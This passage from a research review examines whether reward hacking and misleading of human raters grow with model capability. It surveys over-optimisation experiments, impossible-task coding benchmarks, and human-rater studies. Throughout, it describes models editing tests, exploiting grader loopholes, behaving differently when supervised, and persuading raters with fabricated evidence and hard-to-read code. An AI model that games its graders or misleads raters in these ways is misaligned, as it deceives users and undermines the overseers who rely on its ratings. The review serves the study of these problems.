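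| 2. Gap at equal optimisation pressure | Reward model, its training data, and the method and amount of optimisation | Larger policies have a larger gap | Larger policies have a smaller gap | Equal distance from the starting model may not mean equal pressure |
| 3. Gap on work that raters cannot check | Difficulty of the work | The gap grows with capability, mainly where raters cannot check | The gap shrinks on both kinds of work | Work that is hard to check is often hard to do, so honest mistakes gather there too |
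| 4. Tasks with no honest way to succeed | Tasks and available shortcuts | Stronger models cheat more often | Stronger models stop and report the problem | Weaker models may be unable to cheat |
| 5. Clearer instructions | Task and grader | Bad behaviour continues, in stronger models too | Bad behaviour disappears | A model may treat the task as a game, or the instruction as a hint about grading |
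| 6. Beliefs about the grader or about testing | Model, task and request | Behaviour follows those beliefs, more so in stronger models | Behaviour follows the user's or developer's wishes | A model may infer that users want whatever the grader rewards |
| 7. Immediate and later ratings | Users and conversations | Ratings fall further after the outcome for stronger models | Ratings fall less for stronger models | Users who regret the advice may never say so |

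### Why approval of wrong answers needs a control

Suppose two models misread a contract. The weaker one names the wrong party and contradicts itself, while the stronger one gets only the effect of one clause wrong. Raters will miss the stronger model's mistake more often, even if nobody trained that model on ratings. They will therefore probably approve a larger share of wrong answers from stronger models, whether or not those models exploit their raters. Wen and colleagues count only the questions that both models got wrong, which controls for the difficulty of the questions but not for how easy the mistakes are to see.

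The remedy is to compare each model with a control, which is the same base model taught to answer questions by imitating written examples but not trained on ratings. The figures below are invented. Raters approve 50% of the wrong answers that both versions of the stronger model give after training, compared with 40% for the weaker model.

| Wrong answers that raters approve | Weaker model | Stronger model, subtler mistakes | Stronger model, more exploitation |
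|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on ratings | 30% | 45% | 32% |
| After training on ratings | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Added by training | 10 points | 5 points | 18 points |

Training on ratings made less difference for the stronger model than for the weaker one in the middle column, where the stronger model's mistakes were already hard to spot, and more difference in the last column. Only the last column supports the exploitation prediction, and the two columns look identical without the controls.

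Wen and colleagues compare models before and after training in this way, but they use a single model for each task, so they measure what training adds at only one level of capability. Testing the trend would require repeating the comparison at several levels. As a second control, they train a copy of the model with the same kind of reinforcement learning, but reward it using the answer key instead of a stand-in for human raters, which removes the raters' errors. But a key for multiple-choice questions rewards the choice and not the argument for it, so the copy's arguments may stay unpolished and therefore persuade fewer people.

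In Wen and colleagues' study, raters don't know which model wrote an answer, and no rater judges the same question twice. The researchers also measure the raters' effort, for example by counting the tests they write for a program, since raters might try less hard once the answers look professional.

The policy must also be able to learn to answer correctly during training. ICLR Blogposts argued that a policy that cannot see enough of a passage to answer questions about it can only learn to sound right. Likewise, a reward model that cannot see the passage can only reward answers that sound right. The missing text would then explain a rise in approval, and a developer could fix the problem by supplying the text.

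### Matching the pressure and the difficulty

To compare policies of different sizes, Gao and colleagues keep the reward model fixed and plot the gap against the distance each policy has moved from its starting point. In best-of-N sampling, this distance depends only on the number of answers:

$$\text{KL} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Choosing the best of 16 answers gives a distance of about 1.8, and choosing the best of 1,000 gives about 5.9, whatever the size of the policy. In reinforcement learning, researchers have to measure the distance during training.

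However, distance is an imperfect measure of optimisation pressure. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can drift in ways that don't affect its score, and that a small, targeted change can greatly alter its behaviour. They advise against using distance to compare optimisation methods, and a similar doubt applies to policies of different sizes. Researchers can check their conclusion by also comparing policies whose reward model scores have risen by the same amount. If a better judge scores the same answers, researchers can also estimate both variances in the formula for the real share of a rated gain.

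Researchers also need to hold the reward model's training data fixed. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that how far developers should optimise a policy depends on how many human comparisons the reward model learned from. If a developer collects more comparisons for each new model, the gap may shrink because the reward model has improved. To address this, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines several model sizes with reward designs of different quality in a grid, which can show whether the effect of size depends on how good the rater is. Even a well-matched comparison doesn't predict the gap that users of real releases will experience, because those releases differ in more than capability.

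To test whether the gap is concentrated in work that raters cannot check, researchers need to compare checkable and uncheckable work of similar difficulty. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents a written specification and visible tests, then runs hidden tests on the result. For a database, the visible tests check separately that the program can join tables, group rows and filter groups, while a hidden test requires all three in one query. The specification calls for this combination, so a complete program should pass both sets. The paper defines the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

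An agent that tried to make a program's parts work together and failed would have the same gap as one that aimed only at the visible tests. Larger programs have more parts that can fail to fit, so honest failure could also make the gap grow with program size. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of a model. One would have a thorough rater for databases and a hurried rater for spreadsheets, and the other would have the reverse. If each copy's gap was larger on the work its hurried rater had judged, difficulty could not explain the difference. Repeating the experiment with models of different capability would show whether the difference grows with capability.

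Hidden tests also make mistakes, so *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) combines them with AI judges, a check for edits to the test files, and human review of suspicious cases.

### Taking away the honest route

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) change the tests in ordinary coding tasks so that they contradict the specification. For instance, if a function should return 4 when given 2, the altered test requires 5. In another version, they keep the original test and add a second one that requires a different answer. They tell the agent to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so any program that passes must have taken a shortcut. Because no correct program can pass, the gap between rated and actual helpfulness comes entirely from approving wrong answers, and a stronger model cannot shrink it by solving more of the tasks.

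A model may rarely cheat because it is unwilling to or because it is unable to. *ImpossibleBench* makes some kinds of cheating easy by letting agents edit the test files, but others take more skill. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) varies the difficulty of cheating. Agents play Wordle, a word-guessing game, on a computer that also contains a file with the solution. The six levels of difficulty range from a file that is trivial to find to one that is encrypted and hidden among many folders. Comparing models at the easiest level comes closest to measuring willingness. Counting failed attempts to cheat would also help.

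It can also be unclear whether a shortcut goes against the user's wishes. Gabor and colleagues point out that a user may want a faulty test corrected, even though correcting it breaks an instruction to leave the tests alone. Zhong and colleagues try a version in which the agent can stop and flag the task for a human. A model that has correctly interpreted the request then has something useful to do, and cheating is harder to excuse.

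Changing the instructions tests whether a model cheats because it has misunderstood what the user wants. METR gives the example of a program that played a boat-racing game without any general knowledge of how people meant the game to work, so it had no way to distinguish exploiting the scoring from playing as intended. If a language model cheats for a similar reason, stating plainly what the user wants should stop it, and a more capable model should need less explicit instructions.

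Zhong and colleagues wrote four prompts of increasing strictness. In the loosest, they tell the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests. The two conflict, so a model that cheats still satisfies part of the request. In the strictest, they tell the model to stop and explain if a test contradicts the specification, and not to shape its code around the tests. Cheating under that prompt is hard to explain as a misunderstanding. METR also asks models afterwards whether their actions matched the user's intention, which helps distinguish not knowing the intention from disregarding it.

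METR suggests that a model may see some tasks as games where finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge, especially in cybersecurity, where the task itself calls for hacking. A model may take an instruction not to cheat as a sign that someone is checking, so even one that only pursued high scores might obey it. Continued cheating despite clear instructions not to is therefore stronger evidence for exploitation than obedience is for intent inference.

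### Changing what the model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking, which means conditioning behaviour on beliefs about what the grader rewards. They train two copies of one model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that imply opposite facts. For one copy, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in the programming language Python, while the developer prefers ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then do the same coding tasks, and the researchers calculate

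$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_{\text{comp}}(\text{grader prefers comp}) - \text{rate}_{\text{comp}}(\text{developer prefers comp})$$

where the rate is how often a copy writes comprehensions. If the rates are 70% and 30%, the grader gap is 40 points. It would be negative if the copies mostly followed the developer.

The documents need to say that the grader's taste conflicts with what the developer wants. If they mentioned only the grader's taste, a model might write more comprehensions because it inferred that users like them too, or just because it had read so much about them. Højmark and colleagues put the facts into training documents because models can doubt claims in a prompt. The same method could vary whether a model believes that anyone is grading its work.

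A model can have a grader gap without a gap between rated and actual helpfulness, because following an accurate grader will help people. A model with no grader gap may still exploit its raters out of habit, for example by marking difficult tests as "skip" without considering who will score the result. So a grader gap that grows with capability would support the exploitation prediction, but its absence would only weakly support the alternative.

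### Waiting for the consequences

When users rate a conversation as it ends, the rating depends on what they expect to happen next, and the model has just influenced that expectation. Liang and colleagues call this kind of judgment foresight and contrast it with hindsight, which uses the actual consequences. Asking the same users to rate the conversation again once they know the consequences shows how much of the first rating rested on false hopes. If the exploitation prediction is right, ratings should drop more for stronger models.

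Such a comparison is unreliable if later ratings come only from people who choose to give them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looks for users who express regret, but notes that some may regret acting on advice without returning to say so, and others may never realise they hold a false belief. If 100 out of 1,000 users regret some advice and only ten return to complain, the recorded rate is 1% instead of 10%. If stronger models also left users more firmly convinced of false beliefs, recorded regret could fall while the problem grew.

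Researchers can avoid much of this by choosing users at random in advance and contacting all of them on a set date. Even then, hindsight may be incomplete. A buyer may stay satisfied with a suitable but overpriced television because they never learn that a cheaper one would have met their needs. Liang and colleagues therefore distinguish partial hindsight from full knowledge of the outcome and the alternatives.

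### Trends that are not straight lines

The gap may not change steadily with capability. Suppose a model cheats whenever it cannot solve a task honestly and can find a shortcut. The invented figures below illustrate this rule for three models.

| | Weak model | Medium model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks it can solve honestly | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Remaining tasks on which it can find a shortcut | 10% | 60% | 95% |
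| Tasks on which it cheats | 8% | 30% | 9.5% |

Cheating rises and then falls, although every model has the same disposition to cheat when stuck. A study of the weak and medium models would find a steep rise, one of the medium and strong models a steep fall, and one of the weak and strong models almost nothing. (This is different from the rise and fall in quality under heavier training, where the model's size stays the same.)

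If users then give the strong model harder tasks, half of which it can solve honestly, it will cheat on 47.5% of them. Gabor and colleagues warn that a falling rate on a fixed benchmark may mean that cheating has moved to harder tasks. Researchers can look for this shift by also giving each model tasks that it solves honestly about half the time. On impossible tasks, the three models would cheat 10%, 60% and 95% of the time.

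The gap may also stay close to zero until models reach some threshold of capability. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* has AI judges score a model's reasoning separately for whether it checks its solution against the intended task, predicts what the evaluator will accept, and identifies a way to exploit the difference. Suppose an exploit requires all three skills, and a model's chances of managing each are independent. If each chance rises from 30% to 90%, the model's success rate rises from about 3% to 73%. Extrapolating from small models would miss most of that increase, but measuring the skills separately might give some warning.

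The gap could also fall and then rise, as Christiano's view of better graders implies. No study of current models could rule that out.

### How many wrong answers a study needs

Suppose raters approve 40% of one model's wrong answers and 50% of another's. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5% risk of reporting one when none exists. The number of wrong answers they need from each model is then approximately

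$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.5)}{(0.5 - 0.4)^2} \approx 385$$

A model that is right 60% of the time produces 385 wrong answers in about 960 attempts. A model that is right 95% of the time takes about 7,700 attempts to produce that many, and one that is right 99% of the time takes 38,500.

With an answer key, researchers can pick out the wrong answers automatically, so raters don't have to read thousands of outputs. Raters do need to see some right answers, or they could reject everything. Wen and colleagues took most of their sample from a balanced set of right and wrong answers and reweighted the results afterwards. An equal mix would require 770 answers per model, or 38.5 hours of rating at three minutes each. But raters who see a mistake in every second answer may be more alert than users who see one in twenty, so the experiment could understate how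 often users accept wrong answers. Without a key, someone with more time or expertise would have to judge all 7,700 answers first.

Small studies can detect only large effects. Wen and colleagues' balanced set of 200 questions contains about 100 wrong answers per model, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 20 points. Adding the untrained controls requires more wrong answers, because researchers must then compare two differences. To detect a 10-point difference between what training adds to the weaker model and what it adds to the stronger one, they would need about 770 wrong answers from each of the four models. Impossible tasks would reach that number with far fewer attempts, because every attempt counts.

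## Simulations that optimise a model against an imperfect reward model

To measure how the gap changes during training, researchers have to score thousands of answers at every stage, for each policy and reward model they compare. In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI therefore used a large reward model in place of human raters. Their models are small by today's standards, but much of the later work on over-optimisation uses their design or tests their equations.

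### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, as a stand-in for people. In each pair of answers, they always recorded the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller reward models, or proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised policies against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling. The proxy's score represents rated helpfulness and the gold score represents actual helpfulness, and researchers can easily calculate both for any answer.

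They plotted the scores against the KL divergence between the trained policy π and the starting model π₀. For a prompt *x*, this is

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

If a starting model gives each of two answers half the time, and training changes this to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the change, so Gao and colleagues used its square root, *d*, as their measure of distance. The gain in gold score followed one curve for best-of-N sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

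$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the damage builds up as the policy moves further from its starting point. Each method has its own α and β. The second formula fails very close to the starting point, where its slope would be infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after sampling up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then confirmed that it held for up to 60,000.

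Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. With best-of-N sampling, the gold score is *d*(1 − 0.2*d*) and its slope is 1 − 0.4*d*, which reaches zero at *d* = 2.5. Quality therefore peaks there, at 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25. The proxy scores in the table are also invented. They follow a straight line, 1.2*d*, because Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores rise roughly that way.

| Distance *d* | Answers to choose from | Proxy score | Gold score | Gap |
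|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2.5 | 1,400 | 3.0 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 24 million | 4.8 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 200 billion | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |

The gap between rated and real quality opens long before real quality falls. In this example, a developer who stopped optimising at the peak of real quality would still see a rated gain of 3.0 for a real gain of 1.25. Best-of-N sampling would rarely go past that peak, because it would need so many answers. Reinforcement learning moves a policy much further, but it also has to move further for the same benefit or harm.

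### Two sizes of policy

Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance. The larger policy gave better answers but gained less from the optimisation. A 3-billion-parameter proxy produced similar results. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) also found that larger policies benefit less from RLHF when the reward model stays the same.

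This result fits neither prediction well. If the larger policy had found more of the proxy's errors, its gap should have been wider, and its quality should probably have peaked sooner. If it had been better at doing what the gold model rewards, its gap should have been narrower. The larger policy looks somewhat worse when judged by the share of its rated gain that was real. For example, if the gap is 0.5 for both policies and the real gain is 1.0 for the smaller policy and 0.6 for the larger, then 67% of the smaller policy's rated gain is real, compared with 55% of the larger one's. The larger policy's share is lower partly because it started with better answers and had less room to improve.

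Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Both policies were probably too weak to manipulate a rater, so the experiment could not test adversarial Goodhart. The gold score is correct by definition, so the experiment also leaves out any difference between what labellers choose and what people want. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to position itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. The gold score would include an error of that kind, so the experiment would count it as success.

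### What happens when the rater improves

Changing the reward model had a much larger effect than changing the policy. Larger proxies led to higher gold scores, and the coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. In reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same, so larger proxies helped almost entirely by lowering β. The gold score peaks at a distance of $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals β times that distance. The peak is therefore very sensitive to β. With α at 1, cutting β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a distance of 4.5 to 10.3 and raises it from 1.8 to 3.1.

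More rating data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. Proxies trained on fewer were hardly better than chance. Training a proxy four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not improve the policy's gold score, but training it once on 8,000 different comparisons improved the score substantially.

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues worked out how far more data can help. With *M* comparisons, they found that the largest possible gain in true quality grows roughly as

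$$\sqrt{\min(\text{KL},\, \ln M)}$$

More optimisation therefore stops helping once the divergence is about as large as the logarithm of the number of comparisons, *M*. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, selecting among up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on the square root of ln *M* explained 99% of the variation in peak quality, while a straight line in *M* explained 57%. A curve based on ln *M* fitted almost as well as the square-root curve. The pattern held even when random noise reversed a third of the labels, which supports the argument that a reward model can average out random errors.

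But the returns diminish quickly. If the fitted curve continued beyond the tested range, a further improvement half as large as the one from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take about 15 million comparisons. Human raters could not easily supply that many for each new model. Aouad and colleagues only selected among the answers of a single 4-billion-parameter policy, so their study does not show how policy size affects the gap.

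Reward models also differ in ways their size does not explain. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit the scoring. On average, the models preferred the good answer between 68% and 84% of the time. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones on most types of exploit. One 3-billion-parameter model preferred the good answer only 21% of the time in the "hedge stripping" category.

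A reward model that is more accurate on a fixed test can be worse to train against. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge short stories. Some judges gave a verdict immediately, while others reasoned first. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human-written stories, yet they produced worse policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. When both judge and policy had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the immediate judge peaked at an Elo rating of 961, calculated from pairwise contests. The policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. Making the judge larger generally helped, even when it was already larger than the policy.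 To find out whether raters stay accurate as the policy changes, developers need to test them on answers the policy gives late in training.

### Agents that knew nothing about people

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that more capable agents often earned less true reward. They trained agents from scratch in four simulated environments, using nine deliberately flawed rewards, and made the agents' neural networks between 100 and 10,000 times larger. True reward fell as the networks grew under five of the nine flawed rewards, abruptly in four of them.

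| Environment | What the designers wanted | Flawed rewards tested | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway traffic | Short commutes with little acceleration | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID policy | A balance of health, economic and political costs | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | Points, with smooth movement | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin dosing | A low total cost to the patient | 1 | 1 | 0 |

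In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway and earned reward for a high average speed instead of a short average commute. Smaller networks let the cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped the cars on the slip road. Traffic on the motorway then moved faster, but the cars on the slip road never reached their destinations.

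In the insulin simulation, the reward measured health risk but not cost. An emergency visit cost $1,350 and a unit of insulin $0.32, so preventing one visit offset the cost of about 4,200 extra units. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used so much insulin that the treatment cost more overall.

In one Riverraid experiment, by contrast, larger networks did better on the true goal, which was to score points. Pan and colleagues instead rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints and scored more points. In the other Riverraid experiment, the reward put too little weight on smooth movement. Making the network larger did not reduce true reward, but training it for longer eventually did. Capability and optimisation pressure can therefore have different effects even with the same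 flawed reward.

These experiments show that a flawed reward can do more damage when a more skilful agent pursues it. They are much weaker evidence about language models, because the agents had never read human writing. They knew only their reward, so they could not infer people's intent, such as a driver's wish to get home. The abrupt drops are still a reason not to assume that the smooth curves of Gao and colleagues will continue for much larger models.

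### Language models of different sizes

Several later studies compare more sizes of language model, and their results disagree. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a policy on human preferences without a separate reward model, and found over-optimisation at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, lists this as a case where scale helps, because the largest model over-optimised less than the smallest. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* also found that reward hacking became less common as models grew to 32 billion parameters. A better reward reduced it too, and the two effects added up, but the largest model with the better reward still hacked 11.9% of the time.

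*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the answer can depend on how the gap is measured. A weak AI judge credited medical answers for meeting criteria on a checklist, and a separate panel of judges checked its decisions. Policies of three sizes, the largest with 32 billion parameters, got similar scores from the weak judge, but the larger ones scored higher with the panel, so the gap between their two scores was smaller. However, the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected differed little with size. For all three policies, it was about 39% early in training and then rose by about 25 percentage points.

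*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* reports the steepest rise in hacking with model size. The experimenters trained models to solve programming-contest problems, rewarding them using an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes, one of which let a program pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete tests and at most 10% on a complete set. After the same amount of training, the hack rate was 8% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% for one with 7 billion and 65% for one with 14 billion.

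The 14-billion-parameter model's average score on the incomplete tests rose to 86%. Its score on the complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100, then fell to 12%, leaving a gap of 74 percentage points. Misunderstanding the task does not explain this well, because when the experimenters showed the model a fixed set of hacked programs, the share it acknowledged were wrong rose from 11% early in training to 74% at the end.

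This is the strongest evidence for exploitation among these simulations, although part of the rise probably occurred because the smallest model couldn't find or use the loopholes. Hacking still depended heavily on the quality of the tests. When the experimenters switched the 14-billion-parameter model to the complete tests, its hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps. After 80 steps they brought back the loopholes, and frequent hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

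But capable models do not always learn to hack. In *Investigating reward hacking*, a report by the AI research group EleutherAI, Qwen 3 models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. The researchers used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, some of them difficult, so a trick learned on one problem would often have been useless on the next. In the other study, the three loopholes were always available. Many of the apparent hacks in EleutherAI's report were genuine attempts at a solution that were faulty but passed because the tests were not thorough enough.

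EleutherAI then trained models directly on examples of hacking and tested them on new types of exploit. When asked to hack, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 billion each found about 35% of the exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits about 25% of the time, and Qwen less than 5%. The two models were about equally able to hack, so the difference must come from something else, such as how their developers trained them. Someone comparing models from different families could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of capability.

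*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested whether models could work out an unstated goal. It turned simple grid puzzles into text without telling the models the goal or the scoring rules. In Boat Race, an agent earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction, while a hidden score measures its progress around the track. A Qwen3 reasoning model with 235 billion parameters scored 48 on the hidden measure, out of a maximum of about 50, without any training on the puzzle. The version that does not reason at length scored −9, and 22 when the prompt told it to complete laps. Reasoning helped more than a clear instruction did, which is good evidence that some models can infer what a designer wants.

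Çağatan and Zhao used the visible score to train four smaller models, with between 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters, and all of them learned to move back and forth over a single arrow. The two largest earned about 22 visible points each, with a hidden score near zero. In another puzzle, taking a shortcut lowers the visible score only when a supervisor is present, but always lowers the hidden score. The visible and hidden scores were about 25 and 10 in the two successful runs with 7 billion parameters, and about 40 and 25 with 14 billion. Çağatan and Zhao describe the gap as narrower for the larger model, but it is about 15 points for both in these rounded figures, and the larger model had not finished training. They argue that the models find a rewarded move so quickly that they never try the intended route. If so, intent inference may fail in training because the models explore too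 little.

### What a simulated rater can and cannot show

In a simulation, researchers can change one thing at a time and repeat the experiment as often as they like, which is almost impossible with paid raters. Simulations can show that optimising against an imperfect copy of a rater widens the gap between the copy's ratings and the rater's own, and that a better copy delays this. They can also show whether a larger policy exploits a particular copy more.

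The reliability of a simulated gap depends on the gold standard. A complete set of tests is a fairly reliable standard for code, but the standard for writing is usually another model's judgement. In the short-story experiments, the gold model agreed with readers' votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories, but its accuracy on stories that the policies wrote late in training is unknown. When Raychev and colleagues repeated part of the evaluation with a different judge, the results were inconclusive. The proxy and gold models may also share errors, since developers build both in similar ways. A policy that exploited a shared error would raise both scores, so the measured gap would be too small.

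A fixed reward model also keeps rewarding tricks that a person would soon notice. But a person can get tired, trust a fluent explanation or give up checking a long proof. Researchers have to ask people to judge the answers to find out whether stronger models benefit more from those weaknesses.

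## Experiments in which people judge the answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on ratings makes a model's wrong answers harder for people to catch, using two tasks whose answers could be checked independently. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem from APPS, a set of coding problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

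Llama 2 answered the questions and DeepSeek-Coder wrote the programs. Both were small models, with 7 billion parameters each. They were first trained to imitate written examples, then trained by reinforcement learning to score well on an automated substitute for a human rater. For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models: a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For the programs, a pilot study found that people typically wrote two or three simple tests before deciding, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest APPS tests. This crude rule matched a person's verdicts almost as well as another person did (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63).

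People then judged the models' answers to 250 questions from each dataset. The 35 raters of the question-answering task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Raters earned more money for correct judgments.

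| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Approval of wrong answers, before and after training | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, so nearly all of the extra approval widened the gap between rated and actual helpfulness. In the first column, raters ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than random guessing. If about half the answers were right both before and after training, the same column implies that raters also approved roughly ten percentage points fewer of the right answers. Training had made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart, which is worse than making all answers slightly more convincing.

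Raters spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness does not explain the errors. The error rate rose for between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, which is too many to blame on a few gullible people.

The trained question-answering model produced more convincing made-up evidence, such as statistics, and its arguments consistently supported one answer. Its earlier version's arguments sometimes supported one answer at the start and the other at the end. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and avoided the errors that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. One of its wrong programs passed every test its rater wrote, but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The earlier version's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but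 its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

Wen and colleagues trained control copies on true correctness, and these became more accurate. When people judged their answers to 160 of the 250 questions, approval of wrong answers rose much less. The problem therefore seems to come from the faulty reward rather than reinforcement learning itself, although the question-answering copy's arguments were generally unconvincing.

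### Stories cut short

In 2026, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll published a re-examination of the study in ICLR Blogposts, having originally meant to build on it. When they reran the question-answering experiment, each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the original study's starting model chose B 88.5% of the time.

A possible reason is that the code cut each story to 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the average story has about 5,000. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions and judged that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story, only the question, the two possible answers and the argument they were scoring.

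If 13% of the questions were still answerable and the model could only guess at the rest, even a perfectly honest model would be correct about 57% of the time. Training would then have had little to improve except how the arguments sounded.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the experiment with the general reward model and made three changes. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the policy reason before it answered. This is the run mentioned earlier, in which accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. (The training curves in their appendix start lower, at 36%, and end at 70%.)

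They then kept the new model and prompts but went back to shortening the stories and hiding the text from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement depended on the full text. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, the pattern they had defined as reward hacking. Either the newer model or the new prompts must have stopped that fall, and they did not test which.

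The original authors replied that they limited the information by design, because people with little time cannot check a long text either. This is a fair point about the raters, who had three minutes, while a passage of 5,000 tokens takes perhaps a quarter of an hour to read. A reward model that sees none of the story exaggerates a weakness that raters really have. The argument works less well for the policy, which can normally read the text that a user asks about. The original authors answer that popular training software often shortens texts, and that developers with less computing power than the leading companies still face this problem. Their paper, however, mentioned neither restriction.

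### What remains of the two claims

The human verdicts that Wen and colleagues collected remain valid. People approved more wrong answers after the model was trained, and tricks that a model had learned from an automated stand-in for human judges worked on people who took no part in the training. But the re-examination undermines the claim that this happens under standard training practice, at least for the questions about stories.

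The programming result is more reliable. The experiment's code shortened roughly a third of the problem descriptions, a far smaller share than that of the stories that became useless. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. Nobody has rerun the experiment without those limits, so their effect is unknown. But rewarding a program for passing two easy tests is similar to how a hurried reviewer would judge it, and many real graders are no more thorough.

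The re-examination repeated only one of the three settings and involved no human raters. Its definition of reward hacking also doesn't cover the original study's finding that people approved more wrong answers although accuracy had hardly changed. A model with flat accuracy, like the one trained on shortened stories in the second rerun, could still have become better at misleading people.

Even when the model had the full story, 28% of its answers were wrong, and nobody has measured how many of those people would approve of the wrong answers. Suppose raters approved 70% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones. The gap between approval and accuracy would be 30 points for a model that is right half the time and about 12 points for one that is right 72% of the time. Giving the model the full story could therefore shrink the gap considerably even if its wrong answers were as convincing as before.

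Neither study measures a trend with capability, since Wen and colleagues tested one model per task and the re-examination changed the model, the texts and the prompts together. Together, the studies suggest that a model learns to mislead when its training rewards persuasion and it cannot find the right answer. Llama 2, for example, could take in only 4,096 tokens, so the average story would not have fitted even without the cut. A more capable model may be able to find the right answers, at least until people give it harder work.

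### When the model knows the right answer

In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiments, the chatbot could see every product's features, so it could always answer honestly. The ratings used in training came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, not from people. This model played the customer, chose what to buy and rated the service. As the chatbot was trained further on the simulated customer's immediate ratings, satisfaction rose and true utility fell below zero.

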